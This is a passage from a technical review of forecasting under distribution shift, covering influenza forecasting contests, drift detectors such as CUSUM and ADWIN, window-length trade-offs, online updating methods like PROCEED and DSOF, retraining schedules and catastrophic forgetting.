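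The comparison is deliberately stark, and a forecaster need not fail at either kind of shift for long. A forecaster that repeats the value from the same day of the previous week makes no errors in normal weeks, errs by 14.3 a day in the first week after the fall, and then makes none again. It uses the day of the week as c and keeps a short memory within each value of c. But when the data are noisy, the short memory adds error because the forecaster copies last week's noise into this week's forecast.

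Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern in a public road traffic dataset. They compared Zhao and Shen's method, PROCEED, with a linear regression fitted to just four past examples taken a week apart. PROCEED, which adapts mainly to recent data, generally did well, but its error rose above the regression's at moments when traffic switched to a different pattern that had occurred before. They single out two such moments on one plot, which illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

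The past period that best matches the present also changes over time. Hong and colleagues measured how strongly each dataset correlates with its own values from a day earlier and a week earlier. In electricity consumption, the stronger correlation frequently switched between daily and weekly. In traffic, the weekly correlation was usually stronger, but the daily one was stronger during some periods.

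### Holidays, recessions and drifting seasons

A shift can be predictable without following a fixed cycle. Easter came 55 weeks after the previous Easter in 2025 and 50 weeks after it in 2026, so a model can't infer a constant interval. But anyone can calculate the date centuries ahead, and a model that receives it as an input can treat Easter as a periodic shift. Ramadan is harder to model because it starts about 11 days earlier each year and takes some 33 years to pass through all the seasons. Ten years of demand data cover Ramadan in only about 35 per cent of the calendar year, so the combination of fasting hours and midsummer air conditioning may be new to a forecasting model even though the data include each separately.

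Recessions share a name, but it is much less clear that they share a data distribution. The United States had six between 1980 and 2020, and the last two lasted 18 months and two months. A model could learn from them that demand tends to fall, without learning by how much or for how long. Recessions are also labeled late. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates US recessions, announced in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. For a forecaster, a recession is probably best treated as a novel shift with some loosely relevant precedents.

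A seasonal pattern can recur and drift at the same time. Webb and colleagues give a city's weather as an example of cyclical drift, but only on the assumption that the climate is not changing, and Lesort and colleagues use weather under global warming as an example of a setting where a model has to keep learning. Suppose average winter demand falls by 1 every year. With a tolerance of 2, each winter counts as a recurrence of the one before, but the tenth is 9 below the first, well outside the tolerance. A forecast based on the average of the last ten winters would be 5.5 too high, while one based on last winter alone would be only 1 too high. Data from past winters is still useful here, but recent winters should get more weight than old ones.

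### Influenza after COVID-19

Influenza is the best-documented hard case, because the CDC has run a forecasting contest, FluSight, since the 2013–14 season. Teams submit forecasts every week before anyone knows the outcome. In the years before the pandemic, they forecast the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness, and evaluators compared their forecasts with a baseline built from earlier seasons. ContagionLive's *Flu Forecasting Models Consistently More Accurate Than Historical Baseline Models* reports that over half the models consistently beat that baseline.

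Influenza then almost vanished in 2020–21, and the CDC held no forecasting contest that season. *A stacked ensemble model with NNLS-based weighting for influenza forecasting* notes that models relying on seasonal regularity had few precedents for activity near zero. When the virus returned, its timing was unusual. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, report that the 2021–22 season peaked late, between April and June, and that the 2022–23 season began to climb in early October and peaked in early December, at 26,600 hospital admissions a week.

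FluSight's new baseline carried the previous week's admissions forward, with a spread based on past weekly changes. Six of 23 models beat it in the late season of 2021–22, and 12 of 18 did in the early season of 2022–23. (Both totals include the baseline and FluSight's ensemble, the median of the teams' forecasts.) The flu season's timing and intensity returned to the pre-pandemic range in 2023–24, according to CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, and the baseline then did better than only nine of 28 models.

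These figures resemble the reversal in the demand series, with a crude method based on recent data winning in an unusual season and losing once the season became normal. But the middle season does not fit this pattern, because its timing was also unusual and most models still beat the baseline. Two other explanations for the reversal seem at least as good. FluSight had switched its target to hospital admissions, which hospitals only had to report from February 2022, so the teams began with almost no history and gained some each year. The baseline also had an easier task in 2021–22, when admissions changed less sharply than in the steep rise and fall of the following winter.

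The same change of target makes it harder to compare kinds of model. *A Decade of the Center for Disease Control and Prevention′s FluSight Influenza*, an analysis of ten years of submitted forecasts, found that statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning ones before the pandemic, but not consistently in the later seasons. The loss of a reliable seasonal pattern, the new target data, or both could explain this.

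The clearest failures came during the steep rise of 2022. The ensemble's 95 per cent prediction intervals should have contained the actual value 95 per cent of the time, but over the whole 2022–23 season they did so 86 per cent of the time at one week ahead and 78 per cent at four weeks. In the worst weeks, the figures were 29 and 15 per cent. Mathis and colleagues suggest that the lack of comparable past data contributed to the poor calibration. But in 2023–24, when the season's timing was ordinary, the ensemble's 50 per cent interval still missed both the rise in November and the decline in January. Forecasters knew that influenza would rise around the start of winter, but an annual cycle whose onset varies by several weeks does little to help forecast next week.

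Giving more weight to the models that had recently done best improved state and territory forecasts more than national ones. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* found that, in 2022–23, the best weighted ensemble for national forecasts scored only 3 per cent better than the unweighted median of all the models, while the best for states and territories scored 13 per cent better.

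It is still unclear whether the pre-pandemic seasonal pattern has returned. Hedman (2026), in *Game Over for the Baseline*, compared US hospitalisation rates in the ten seasons before the pandemic with those in the three from 2022–23 to 2024–25. The average peak rose from 5.1 to 11.1 weekly admissions per 100,000 people, and the median peak moved from week 9 of the year to week 50. Hedman classes 2023–24 as an anomaly, but the CDC placed it within the normal range. Three seasons are too few to settle the question, and a median of three week numbers is unreliable, especially because the numbering restarts each January.

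Hedman also reports that influenza became far more regular, with the strength of its seasonality rising from 0.14 to 0.98 on a scale with a maximum of 1. This is doubtful because the earlier series has only about 30 weeks of data per season, and if the analysis joined the seasons end to end, a 52-week cycle would not line up with the winters. The later series covers little more than two 52-week cycles. *A hybrid STL–LightGBM framework with probabilistic forecasting for Influenza A incidence* cites a study of eight world regions that found irregular timing after the pandemic and no simple return to the old pattern.

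Influenza's return was a recurring shift in some respects and a novel one in others. Admissions rose, peaked and fell as they had in earlier epidemics, so a model whose c was the stage of the epidemic had relevant examples. For a model whose c was the week of the year, past examples were misleading, because early June had always been quiet. At the start of the 2024–25 season, Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, hedged between the two. Its first influenza forecast was a plain average of two models based on the usual course of the season and one that extended the recent trend, according to its *season summary 2025 presentation*.

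## Detecting a change that matters

A drift detector is a rule that raises an alarm when a data stream's behavior changes. The alarm may prompt an engineer to investigate or a program to retrain the model. Many detectors, including those in *Fast Online Changepoint Detection* (2024), check the residuals for bias caused by a shift.

### Adding up the residuals

One bad forecast may be noise, but a run of misses in the same direction probably isn't. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds the misses up. To catch a fall in demand, it keeps a running total S that starts at 0:

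S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + (forecast − observed) − k)

The test raises an alarm when the total S_t exceeds a threshold h. At every step, it subtracts a slack k from the total to allow for noise. A second total, computed with the sign of the residual reversed, detects rises.

In the demand series, the forecasts are the learned averages, 100 for weekdays and 60 for weekends. With k = 10, h = 25 and no noise, S stays at 0 until demand changes. If weekday demand drops to 80 on a Monday, each weekday adds 20 − 10 = 10 to S, which reaches 30 and triggers the alarm on Wednesday. If the drop comes on a Thursday, S reaches 20 by Friday, but the weekend forecasts are still right, so subtracting k on both weekend days returns S to 0. The alarm then comes the following Wednesday. Keeping a separate total for weekdays avoids this reset.

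The Page–Hinkley test is a close relative. S always equals a plain cumulative sum minus the lowest value that sum has reached, and Page–Hinkley uses this form. It usually takes the size of the error, x, and measures it against the average so far, x̄, instead of a fixed target:

m_t = sum of (x_i − x̄_i − k) for i = 1 to t

alarm when m_t − (lowest m so far) > h

Larger values of k and h reduce false alarms but delay detection. SAS, the statistics software company, describes choosing them by average run length, the expected number of observations before an alarm. The run length should be long when nothing has changed and short after a shift. In the demand series, where the noise has a standard deviation of 5, k = 10 and h = 25 would almost never give a false alarm if the noise followed a bell curve. Setting k = 2.5 and h = 10 would usually catch the fall on its first day but give a false alarm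 about once every 39 days. A large k also hides small shifts. With k = 10, a permanent fall of 8 would go unnoticed for more than a year on average.

### Saturdays against Saturdays

Now suppose that someone feeds raw demand into the same CUSUM and measures it against 100. On the first Saturday demand is 60, so the total rises to 40 − 10 = 30 and the alarm goes off, although nothing has changed. If the total restarts at 0 after each alarm, the alarm goes off every Saturday and Sunday. If it doesn't restart, each weekend adds 60 and the next five weekdays remove only 50, so from the third Saturday onwards the total never drops below the threshold.

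Laub, El Karoui and colleagues (2020) got much the same result with calls to a French insurer in *Quickest detection in practice in presence of seasonality*. They wanted to detect a 20 per cent rise in calls quickly enough to bring in extra staff, and chose a threshold that should have given about one false alarm a year. With a constant average as the baseline, the CUSUM raised an alarm nearly every week and was above the threshold about 80 per cent of the time, because most weekdays were busier than an average that included quiet Saturdays. The weekly alarms stopped when they used a baseline that allowed for the time of day, the day of the week, the month, the long-term trend and days after holidays.

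They also altered the data so that on every third Tuesday the morning's calls came in the afternoon. The CUSUM raised an alarm on each of those Tuesdays. Once the baseline included the pattern, the CUSUM total stayed near zero on those days. A recurring shift therefore sets off a residual-based detector only if the forecaster hasn't learned it.

Even a correct alarm does not show whether a change will last or whether it is a return to a known regime. On 15 June 2018, Laub and colleagues' detector responded to a surge in calls at about nine in the morning, but the surge ended almost immediately, so extra staff called in for the afternoon would not have been needed. In the demand series, a one-week strike, a holiday shutdown missing from the calendar and a permanent factory closure could all cut weekday demand by 20. The residuals would be identical up to the alarm on the third day, so no rule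 that uses only residuals could tell these cases apart at that point. *Fast Forecasting of Unstable Data Streams for On-Demand Service Platforms* (2023) warns that training only on data after an estimated break can produce worse forecasts than ignoring the break.

### Comparing two windows

CUSUM works best when the operator knows roughly what size of shift to expect. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, makes no such assumption. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it to choose its own window length. It stores recent values, such as errors rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. As *Scalable Detection of Concept Drifts on Data Streams with Parallel Adaptive Windowing* describes the procedure, ADWIN tries every split of the window into two large enough parts after each new value. If the parts differ enough, it reports drift and removes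 the oldest data until they no longer do. In the basic version, an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁ differ enough when their averages are further apart than

ε = √[ (1/2)(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · ln(4n/δ) ]

Here n is n₀ + n₁, and δ limits the probability of a false alarm at any one step. The window grows while the regime is stable and shrinks after a shift.

This generality makes ADWIN slower. Dividing the absolute weekday residuals in the demand series by 40 puts nearly all of them between 0 and 1, and their average rises from about 0.1 to 0.5 after the fall. With 100 weekdays of earlier data and δ = 0.05, ε does not drop below this difference of 0.4 until about 42 weekdays after the fall. CUSUM took three weekdays, but only because its settings suited a fall of 20 in noise of a known size. Practical versions of ADWIN also use the variance of the values, which makes them faster.

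The formula also assumes independent values, and residuals often depend on one another. If each residual retains 80 per cent of the previous one, the average of a long window has about three times the standard deviation it would have under independence, so an ordinary run of high errors can look like a shift. Hinder and colleagues conclude in their paper on dependent data that drift tests built for independent observations cannot be used successfully on time-dependent ones. That seems too strong for a detector with a threshold tuned on the stream's own residuals, but it does apply to the advertised false-alarm rates.

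### Watching only the inputs

A detector that scores whole forecasts can't detect drift until the outcomes are known. Input-based detectors avoid this delay by comparing recent inputs with a reference sample. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tested several of them under daily monitoring of tabular data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gave few false alarms and flagged up to 90 per cent of the days with drift when the drift was large. Another test, maximum mean discrepancy, also gave very few false alarms, but it detected almost no drift with its default settings.

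No input-based detector can detect a change in P(Y|X) that leaves P(X) unchanged. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) created such a change in two datasets, and none of its monitoring measures moved at all. A model's uncertainty estimates do not help if the model computes them from the inputs. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), which concerns models that rank shares, proves that no combination of such estimates can detect this kind of change better than chance.

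In forecasting, input monitoring often misses a change only at first, because the new outcomes soon enter the look-back window. It keeps missing the change when the inputs don't include past values of the target, as with Google Flu Trends, whose only inputs were search volumes.

Input-based detectors also react to harmless changes. A variable the model barely uses may change a lot, so a large distance between old and new inputs does not imply a large loss of accuracy.

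### When a larger error calls for no new model

Operators care about forecast errors, but these can grow even when no better forecast is available. If the noise in the demand series doubled to a standard deviation of 10, the MSE would rise from about 25 to 100, and retraining would not reduce it. The MSE can also stay the same when a better forecast is available. If the noise instead fell to a standard deviation of 3 while average demand dropped by 4, the MSE would still be 9 + 16 = 25, although a corrected forecast could bring it down to 9. A CUSUM of signed residuals with a small slack would detect this shift, but a detector fed squared errors would not.

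*On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this point. If the lowest achievable error stays constant, a change in a model's error corresponds to the need for a new model. Otherwise, error-based detectors can give false alarms and miss real changes.

The error of a model that is too simple can also be an unreliable sign of change. Electricity demand rises in both cold and hot weather, so a straight line fitted to winter data will fail in summer even though the relation between temperature and demand is the same all year. *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*, by Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, shows that a simple model can also hide a change in P(Y|X), because its error may stay the same. They conclude that no detector of changes in P(Y|X) works on every possible stream. Detectors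 of change in P(X), or in the joint distribution P(X,Y), don't face this limit when the observations are independent and plentiful.

Error-based detectors can still be useful. In their survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) call a model's error a reasonable guide to when to update that model, but they reject it as a general way to monitor machinery or infrastructure, where a fault may matter even if a model's error does not change.

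### How detectors score

A detector tuned to avoid false alarms can miss most or all shifts. *What Changed?* (2026) adjusted detectors until they gave no false alarms on streams without drift, then tested them on streams with drift. On SEA, an artificial classification benchmark, Page–Hinkley missed every shift and ADWIN missed 60 per cent. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which watches for a classifier's error rate to rise well above its lowest level, could not be adjusted this way because it gave false alarms at every setting tried. The error-based detectors that could be adjusted raised alarms even when only the input distribution, P(X), had changed.

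Hinder and colleagues' experiments on how hard drift is to detect had a similar result. On electricity price data, DDM combined with one standard classifier detected the one real change in P(Y|X) in 96 per cent of runs. But it also raised alarms in an average of 5.4 of the seven stretches without any change, so an alarm was weak evidence of a real change. These were classification tasks, and the researchers had shuffled the real data to remove unknown drift, which also removed any seasonal cycle. A detector on a seasonal forecasting stream also has the problem of the weekly alarms.

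A detector's score also depends on the scoring rules. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts an alarm as true only if it comes within a set maximum delay after a shift. If the maximum were two days, the CUSUM alarm on the third weekday would count as false and the fall as missed. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that its measure of average delay covers only the shifts a detector finds. A detector that catches one shift immediately and misses nine others therefore has an excellent average delay.

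### AdaptLSTM

AdaptLSTM is a recent forecasting system built around a detector. Miao, Yang and Cai (2026), in *AdaptLSTM*, designed it to forecast the load on cloud servers without the expense of updating the model at every step. The forecaster is an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, which reads 12 minutes of data and forecasts the next four. The detector raises an alarm when

average of recent errors > α · average error on validation data

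with α = 1. It averages up to 20 recent errors. Each alarm triggers one small update to the model and clears the stored errors, and the detector needs at least five new ones before it can fire again. (The published pseudocode waits for all 20, but that would allow only 15 alarms in the test, far fewer than the paper reports.)

Miao and colleagues tested the system on two public datasets from Alibaba, one of machines and one of containers, which are isolated units of software that share machines. They added four kinds of artificial drift to test streams of 301 steps. For sudden drift, they multiplied the data by 1.5 from the midpoint. The table gives the MAE for that case, with the number of updates in brackets.

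| When the model updates | Machines | Containers |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.1776 (0) | 0.1289 (0) |
| Every 8 steps | 0.1684 (37) | 0.0383 (37) |
| Every 5 steps | 0.1670 (60) | 0.0347 (60) |
| After an AdaptLSTM alarm | 0.1674 (42) | 0.0261 (about 31) |
| Every step | 0.1641 (300) | 0.0182 (300) |

On containers, AdaptLSTM beat both fixed schedules in all four kinds of drift. The results on machines are less convincing. Updating every five steps beat AdaptLSTM in all four cases, though it took more updates. Updating every eight steps beat it in three of the four, with about as many updates or slightly fewer. In a separate test in the same paper, fixed schedules did worse than AdaptLSTM in every case, but the two sets of results are hard to reconcile. Under gradual drift, 36 scheduled updates gave an MAE of 0.1687 in one test and 37 gave 0.1665 in the other.

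The saving is also smaller than it first appears. Miao and colleagues report that, on machines, AdaptLSTM achieved 54 per cent of the benefit of constant updating with 20 per cent of the updating. The 20 per cent is calculated from the preset share of machines selected, but each update uses data from all of them. In a timed run, AdaptLSTM spent 45 per cent less time on updates than the model that updated at every step.

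ADWIN and DDM never fired in any of these tests, and Page–Hinkley fired once in each machine test. Miao and colleagues conclude that such detectors do not suit forecasting errors. This is plausible for ADWIN on machines, where the error rose only slightly after the shift. On containers, the averages imply that the error of the model without updates rose about sevenfold, from roughly 0.03 to 0.23. After the paper's rescaling, that is a rise of at least 0.4, which exceeds ADWIN's threshold ε of about 0.26 for 150 values on each side. ADWIN should therefore have fired, so a fault in the setup seems more likely than a limit of the method.

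In the most revealing test, which had no artificial drift, AdaptLSTM still raised 35 alarms on machines, against 42 with the sudden shift. Miao and colleagues attribute these alarms to mild natural drift, and the updates did lower the MAE from 0.1652 to 0.1629. But with α = 1 the threshold is the model's ordinary average error, so normal fluctuations will often push the error above it. The lower MAE does not prove that the alarms were right either, because *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* showed that replacing a classifier whenever a detector fires can raise accuracy even if the detector fires without detecting any change.

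On containers without artificial drift, AdaptLSTM's detector never fired, and the MAE stayed at 0.0312. The model that updated at every step had an MAE of 0.0139. Miao and colleagues describe the lack of updates as sensible restraint in a stable stream, but AdaptLSTM compares the model's error only with its past error, so it could not detect that a much better forecast was available.

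## Learning from recent data: windows, online updates and retraining

A detector can signal when to update a model, but someone still has to choose the data for the update. Most methods use the newest data. This recency-based adaptation needs no earlier example of the new regime, but it needs a rule for how far back the data should go.

### The length of the window

Suppose that the average of a series rises by D at every step, and that observations scatter around it with standard deviation s. A forecaster predicts the next value as the mean of the last n observations. Noise in that mean adds s²/n to the expected squared error. The n observations also lie (n + 1)/2 steps before the target on average, so the forecast is too low by D(n + 1)/2. Leaving aside the noise in the target itself, which no forecaster can remove, this gives

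excess squared error = s²/n + D²(n + 1)²/4

A longer window shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives n²(n + 1) = 2s²/D², so the best window is close to

n = (2s²/D²)^(1/3)

With s = 10 and D = 0.1, the best window has about 27 observations and an excess error of 5.7. A window of 7 observations has an excess error of 14.4, nearly all from noise, and a window of 365 has an excess error of 335, nearly all from drift. If the drift were eight times as fast, the best window would be about a quarter as long and its excess error about four times as large.

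A fitted trend line could extrapolate a perfectly steady drift, but real drift is rarely so regular. If the average instead took random steps up or down with a standard deviation of 0.1, the steps would partly cancel out and the best window would be about 173 observations. The best window also depends on the forecast horizon. For a forecast 96 steps ahead in the steadily rising series, it is only 10 observations. Its excess error is still 111, compared with 123 for the window of 27, because most of the error comes from drift after the forecast is made, which no choice of window can prevent.

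The cube root also appears in a much more general result. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, start from an established error bound for a classifier trained on the last r observations. It is proportional to

√(v/r) + rΔ

where Δ is the most that the distribution can change in one step and v measures how flexible the model is. The best r grows in proportion to (v/Δ²)^(1/3), so a model eight times as flexible needs twice the window, and its error bound doubles.

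Nobody knows Δ in practice, so Mazzetto and Upfal give a procedure that works without it. It starts with the latest observation and compares estimates from the last r and the last 2r observations. It doubles the window as long as noise could explain the difference. They prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window, although the constants in the proof are large.

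This procedure fails when demand follows a weekly cycle. In the demand series before the fall, the average on a Sunday night is about 60 over the last two days and about 80 over the last four. If the allowance for noise is less than 20, the procedure stops at two days and estimates demand at 60, which is right for Sunday but 40 too low for Monday. The guarantee covers only the distribution at the latest observation, and a periodic shift changes that distribution the next day.

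After an abrupt shift, the obvious rule is to discard everything from before it. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that this can waste useful data. For a simple average, the condition is short. If the average moves by d, adding v₁ old observations to v₂ new ones lowers the expected squared error whenever

d² < s² (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

Three weekdays after the fall of 20 in the demand series, the mean of the new weekdays has an excess error of 8.3. Including the 100 old weekdays in the mean raises the excess error to 377. If demand had fallen by only 2, including them would lower the error to 4.0, and they would keep helping until the seventh new weekday. Old data are also more useful if the noise increased at the break, because the older observations are then more precise.

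Pesaran and Timmermann assume in their proofs that the model's inputs are independent of the noise, which excludes any model that uses past values of its target as inputs. They rely on simulations for those models. In practice, an operator also has to estimate the date and size of the break, and these estimates are usually poor. Pesaran and Timmermann therefore suggest averaging the forecasts from several windows, which they expect to work better than a single window when breaks are small.

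### Updating a neural forecaster at every step

Pesaran and Timmermann advise using at least two or three times as many observations as the model has unknown parameters. A neural forecaster may have a million parameters, so 27 observations are far too few to refit one. Online methods keep the weights from earlier training and update them after each new observation. Each update is a gradient step, which changes the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the latest error. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

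A learning rate is a window length in another form. The simplest online forecaster stores one number, m, and updates it by

m ← m + a · (observed − m)

Exponential smoothing gradually reduces the weight of old observations instead of dropping them from a window. In the steadily drifting series, a smoothing rate of a = 2/(n + 1) gives the same excess error as the mean of the last n observations, so the best window of 27 observations corresponds to a rate of 1/14. A higher rate follows the drift more closely but adds more noise to the forecast.

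Models that forecast a whole horizon need more time after a shift to collect training data that reflects only the new conditions. Each training pair consists of a look-back window of L observations and the H observations that follow it, so the first pair that lies wholly after the shift requires L + H new observations. With hourly data and L and H both 96, that takes eight days. Pairs that span the shift are available sooner, but they can teach the model the wrong pattern. If demand drops from 100 to 80, these pairs include windows near 100 followed by values near 80. A model that learns from them to forecast 20 below its window will forecast about 60 once its window contains only values near 80.

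These delays did not show up in early tests of online forecasters. *Learning Fast and Slow for Online Time Series Forecasting* (Pham, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced FSNet, which later methods used as a benchmark. FSNet builds on a temporal convolutional network, which slides small filters along the series. Besides taking gradient steps, it keeps a running average of each layer's gradients. A small adapter uses that average to rescale the layer's weights and outputs. Each layer also has a memory of 32 past adjustments, which FSNet uses when recent gradients point nearly opposite to the longer-run average.

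Pham and colleagues tested FSNet on ETTh2, a dataset of hourly load and oil-temperature readings from an electricity transformer. At a horizon of 24 steps, FSNet had an MSE of 0.687, against 0.830 for a TCN with plain gradient updates. But the test leaked future values, because it scored the model on steps the model had just trained on. The test also involved very little forecasting. In an example from Lau and colleagues, with a look-back window of 5 steps and a horizon of 4, the model at step 10 takes steps 3 to 7 as input and predicts steps 8 to 11, although steps 8 to 10 have already happened.

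Zhao and Shen reran FSNet with the full feedback delay. The table gives the MSE on ETTh2 at three horizons.

| Model and updates | H = 24 | H = 48 | H = 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSNet, with leaked values | 0.687 | 0.846 | 1.087 |
| FSNet, with the delay | 3.079 | 4.247 | 6.213 |
| TCN, never updated | 3.156 | 4.141 | 6.019 |
| PatchTST, never updated | 2.880 | 4.103 | 6.178 |
| PatchTST, plain gradient steps | 2.092 | 3.434 | 5.770 |
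| PatchTST with PROCEED | 1.735 | 3.114 | 5.555 |

With the delay, FSNet was only 2 per cent better than a frozen TCN at 24 steps, and it was worse at 48 and 96. The gains held up better on other datasets, but they are hard to interpret. On electricity consumption at 24 steps, the frozen TCN had an MSE of 57.8 and FSNet 6.1, while a frozen PatchTST had 4.2. The two frozen models were trained on the same data and faced the same drift, so much of FSNet's improvement there probably came from correcting weaknesses in the TCN.

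Lau and colleagues found that delayed updates can make forecasts worse. The updates raised the MSE of DLinear, a simple linear forecaster, from 2.27 to 3.04 on ETTh2 at a horizon of 24 steps. On road traffic, at a horizon of one step, they made DLinear diverge to an MSE of about 10¹⁵. *Act Now* (2024), which identified the leakage independently, also warns that online updating may damage forecasts once the leakage is removed.

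### Two methods that respect the delay

Zhao and Shen designed PROCEED to estimate what has changed since the last complete training pair. It works in four steps:

1. The forecaster takes a gradient step on the newest complete pair.
2. Two small networks summarise that pair and the present look-back window as lists of numbers. The difference between the lists is the estimate of drift.
3. Another network converts this difference into factors that rescale the forecaster's weights.
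4. The rescaled model makes its forecast, and PROCEED then discards the rescaling.

The extra networks learn before deployment from historical samples in shuffled order, which creates many artificial shifts, and stay frozen afterwards. Zhao and Shen suggest that a shift into an unfamiliar regime may still resemble an earlier shift in direction and size. They checked this on one dataset of electrical transformer readings, taken every 15 minutes, at a horizon of 24 steps. The estimated shifts in the online data overlapped with those in the training data much more than the regimes did. The networks would still not have learned about a shift like a lockdown if the history contained nothing similar.

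PROCEED reduced error by an average of 10.3 per cent against a frozen PatchTST and 12.9 per cent against a frozen iTransformer, another transformer-based model. Without the drift estimate, the MSE was 4.9 and 7.3 per cent higher, so plain gradient steps account for roughly half the improvement. These steps also help more with large errors than with ordinary ones, cutting PatchTST's MSE by 27 per cent but its MAE by only 11 per cent on ETTh2 at 24 steps. Zhao and Shen suspect that updating mainly helps in rare cases where the frozen model is far off. *Unmix Drift* (2026) builds on PROCEED by comparing past and present data component by component before combining the differences.

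DSOF, a method by Lau and colleagues, uses observations from horizons that are still incomplete. A small "student" network corrects the forecasts of a main model. After each observation, both train on a random batch of recent input-target pairs with complete horizons. The student then trains alone on a provisional target, which combines the newest observation with the main model's own forecasts for the other H − 1 steps of the horizon and gives later steps less weight.

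With DLinear as the main model, DSOF reduced the MSE on ETTh2 at 24 steps from 2.27 for the frozen model to 1.70. Most of the improvement came from the batches of recent pairs, which gave 1.75 by themselves, while the provisional targets alone gave 2.20. (The paper labels its result without either component as delayed updating, but the figures match those for the frozen model.) Zhao and Shen object that the forecasts used to fill in the provisional target may be out of date after a shift. DSOF does not always reduce error, and on electricity consumption at 24 steps it raised iTransformer's MSE from 4.12 to 5.16.

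Online updates take little computing time for most hourly series. One DSOF update with DLinear took 31 milliseconds on electricity data from 321 customers and 64 milliseconds on traffic data from 862 sensors. A plain delayed gradient step took 6 and 11 milliseconds, respectively. Zhao and Shen also tried training on every partly complete pair as well as the newest complete one, which barely improved accuracy and can multiply the time or memory by up to 96 at the longest horizon.

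### How often to retrain

Training a model from scratch takes much more compute than a gradient step, so operators usually do it on a schedule. Zhao and Shen suggest retraining once a month and updating the model daily in between. Whether even monthly retraining is worth the compute depends on how much the data drift.

Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested how the retraining interval affects forecasts of retail sales. The data covered daily sales of 28,298 product-and-store combinations at Walmart and weekly sales of 15,053 products from online sellers. Zanotti used ten kinds of model, each trained on all the series in a dataset together, and varied the retraining interval from a week to a year. Even with no retraining for a year, the point forecasts' error rose by less than 5 per cent. Forecasts of the whole range of possible sales got worse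 by up to 5 or 6 per cent.

Monthly retraining often cut computing time by about 75 per cent compared with weekly retraining, and training only once cut it by about 90 per cent. For neural networks on the daily data, monthly retraining could save less than 30 per cent. Zanotti estimates that daily forecasting for a retailer of Walmart's size would cost about $750,000 with weekly retraining and $250,000 with none. The best retraining interval for point forecasts was three to four weeks on the daily data and eight to ten weeks on the weekly data. For forecasts of the range, it was about two weeks on the daily data and four weeks on the weekly data. These intervals scored best in hindsight, so an operator choosing in advance would probably do slightly worse.

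Spiliotis and Petropoulos reached a similar conclusion in 2024 for exponential smoothing, a family of simple models fitted to one series at a time. According to *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (2026), they tested approaches ranging from choosing the model's form again at every review to changing nothing.

Zanotti's result is weak evidence about shifts, however, because neither retail dataset had significant drift. When D is close to zero, new data can only reduce the noise term, which was already small with thousands of series. The models also received new sales figures as inputs between trainings. A model whose inputs include last week's average can partly follow a change in level even when its weights are fixed.

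Frequent retraining may also fail to fix a forecast if the training set keeps growing, as Zanotti's did. Four weeks after the fall in the demand series, a weekday average refitted on all the data combines 100 old weekdays with 20 new ones. It forecasts 96.7, which is still 16.7 too high. Dropping the old weekdays would reduce this error, but retraining every night would not.

Some operators retrain when a detector raises an alarm. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) compared this with weekly, fortnightly and monthly retraining of models that forecast computing capacity. In some cases, using the detector reduced retraining and improved accuracy. For at least one series, though, frequent scheduled retraining was substantially more accurate.

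A rough cost calculation can help decide whether to retrain. In an example from *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026), retraining costs about $1,000 and degraded forecasts cost $500 a day, so retraining pays if the model would otherwise stay out of date for more than two days. This assumes that the new model removes the extra error, but two days after a novel shift, a neural forecaster with L and H both at 96 hours would not have one complete training pair from the new regime.

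### Forgetting the regimes that are absent

Recent data are useful during a gradual shift because yesterday's regime is nearly the same as today's. After a novel shift, recent data are the only direct evidence of the new regime. For a recurring shift, the most relevant data may be a week or a year old, which is probably why a weekly regression sometimes beat PROCEED on road traffic.

A model that keeps learning from recent data also loses what it learned about other regimes, which machine-learning researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This can happen quickly. In the forecaster that stores a single number, with a learning rate of 1/14, an old value's weight falls to (13/14)⁹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent, after 90 days in another regime.

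Having separate inputs for each regime does not fully prevent the problem. Suppose a model forecasts demand as

demand = base + w · weekend

where base is 100, w is −40 and weekend is 1 on Saturdays and Sundays and 0 otherwise. After weekday demand falls to 80, online updates lower the base to 80 as well. The weekend forecast drops to 40, although weekend demand still averages 60. When the weekend comes, gradient steps split the correction equally between base and w. The weekend forecast recovers to 60, but the base rises to 90, so Monday's forecast is 10 too high. If the model fits each part of the week fully before the next begins, the initial weekend error halves every week, from 20 to 10 to 5.

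Separate weekday and weekend averages would have avoided this, because weekday updates would not change the weekend average. In a neural network, most weights help to forecast several regimes, much as the base does here. The training error on summer data does not penalize worse winter forecasts, so the updates can change weights that winter forecasts need.

Pham and colleagues tested whether FSNet's memory helped on an artificial series that switched abruptly between rules and returned to earlier ones. At a horizon of one step, where feedback arrives after one step and no future information can leak, the memory lowered MSE from 1.73 to 1.39. In a version with gradual transitions, it raised MSE slightly, from 1.73 to 1.76. The memory stores adjustments to the network, but the network's main weights continue to change.

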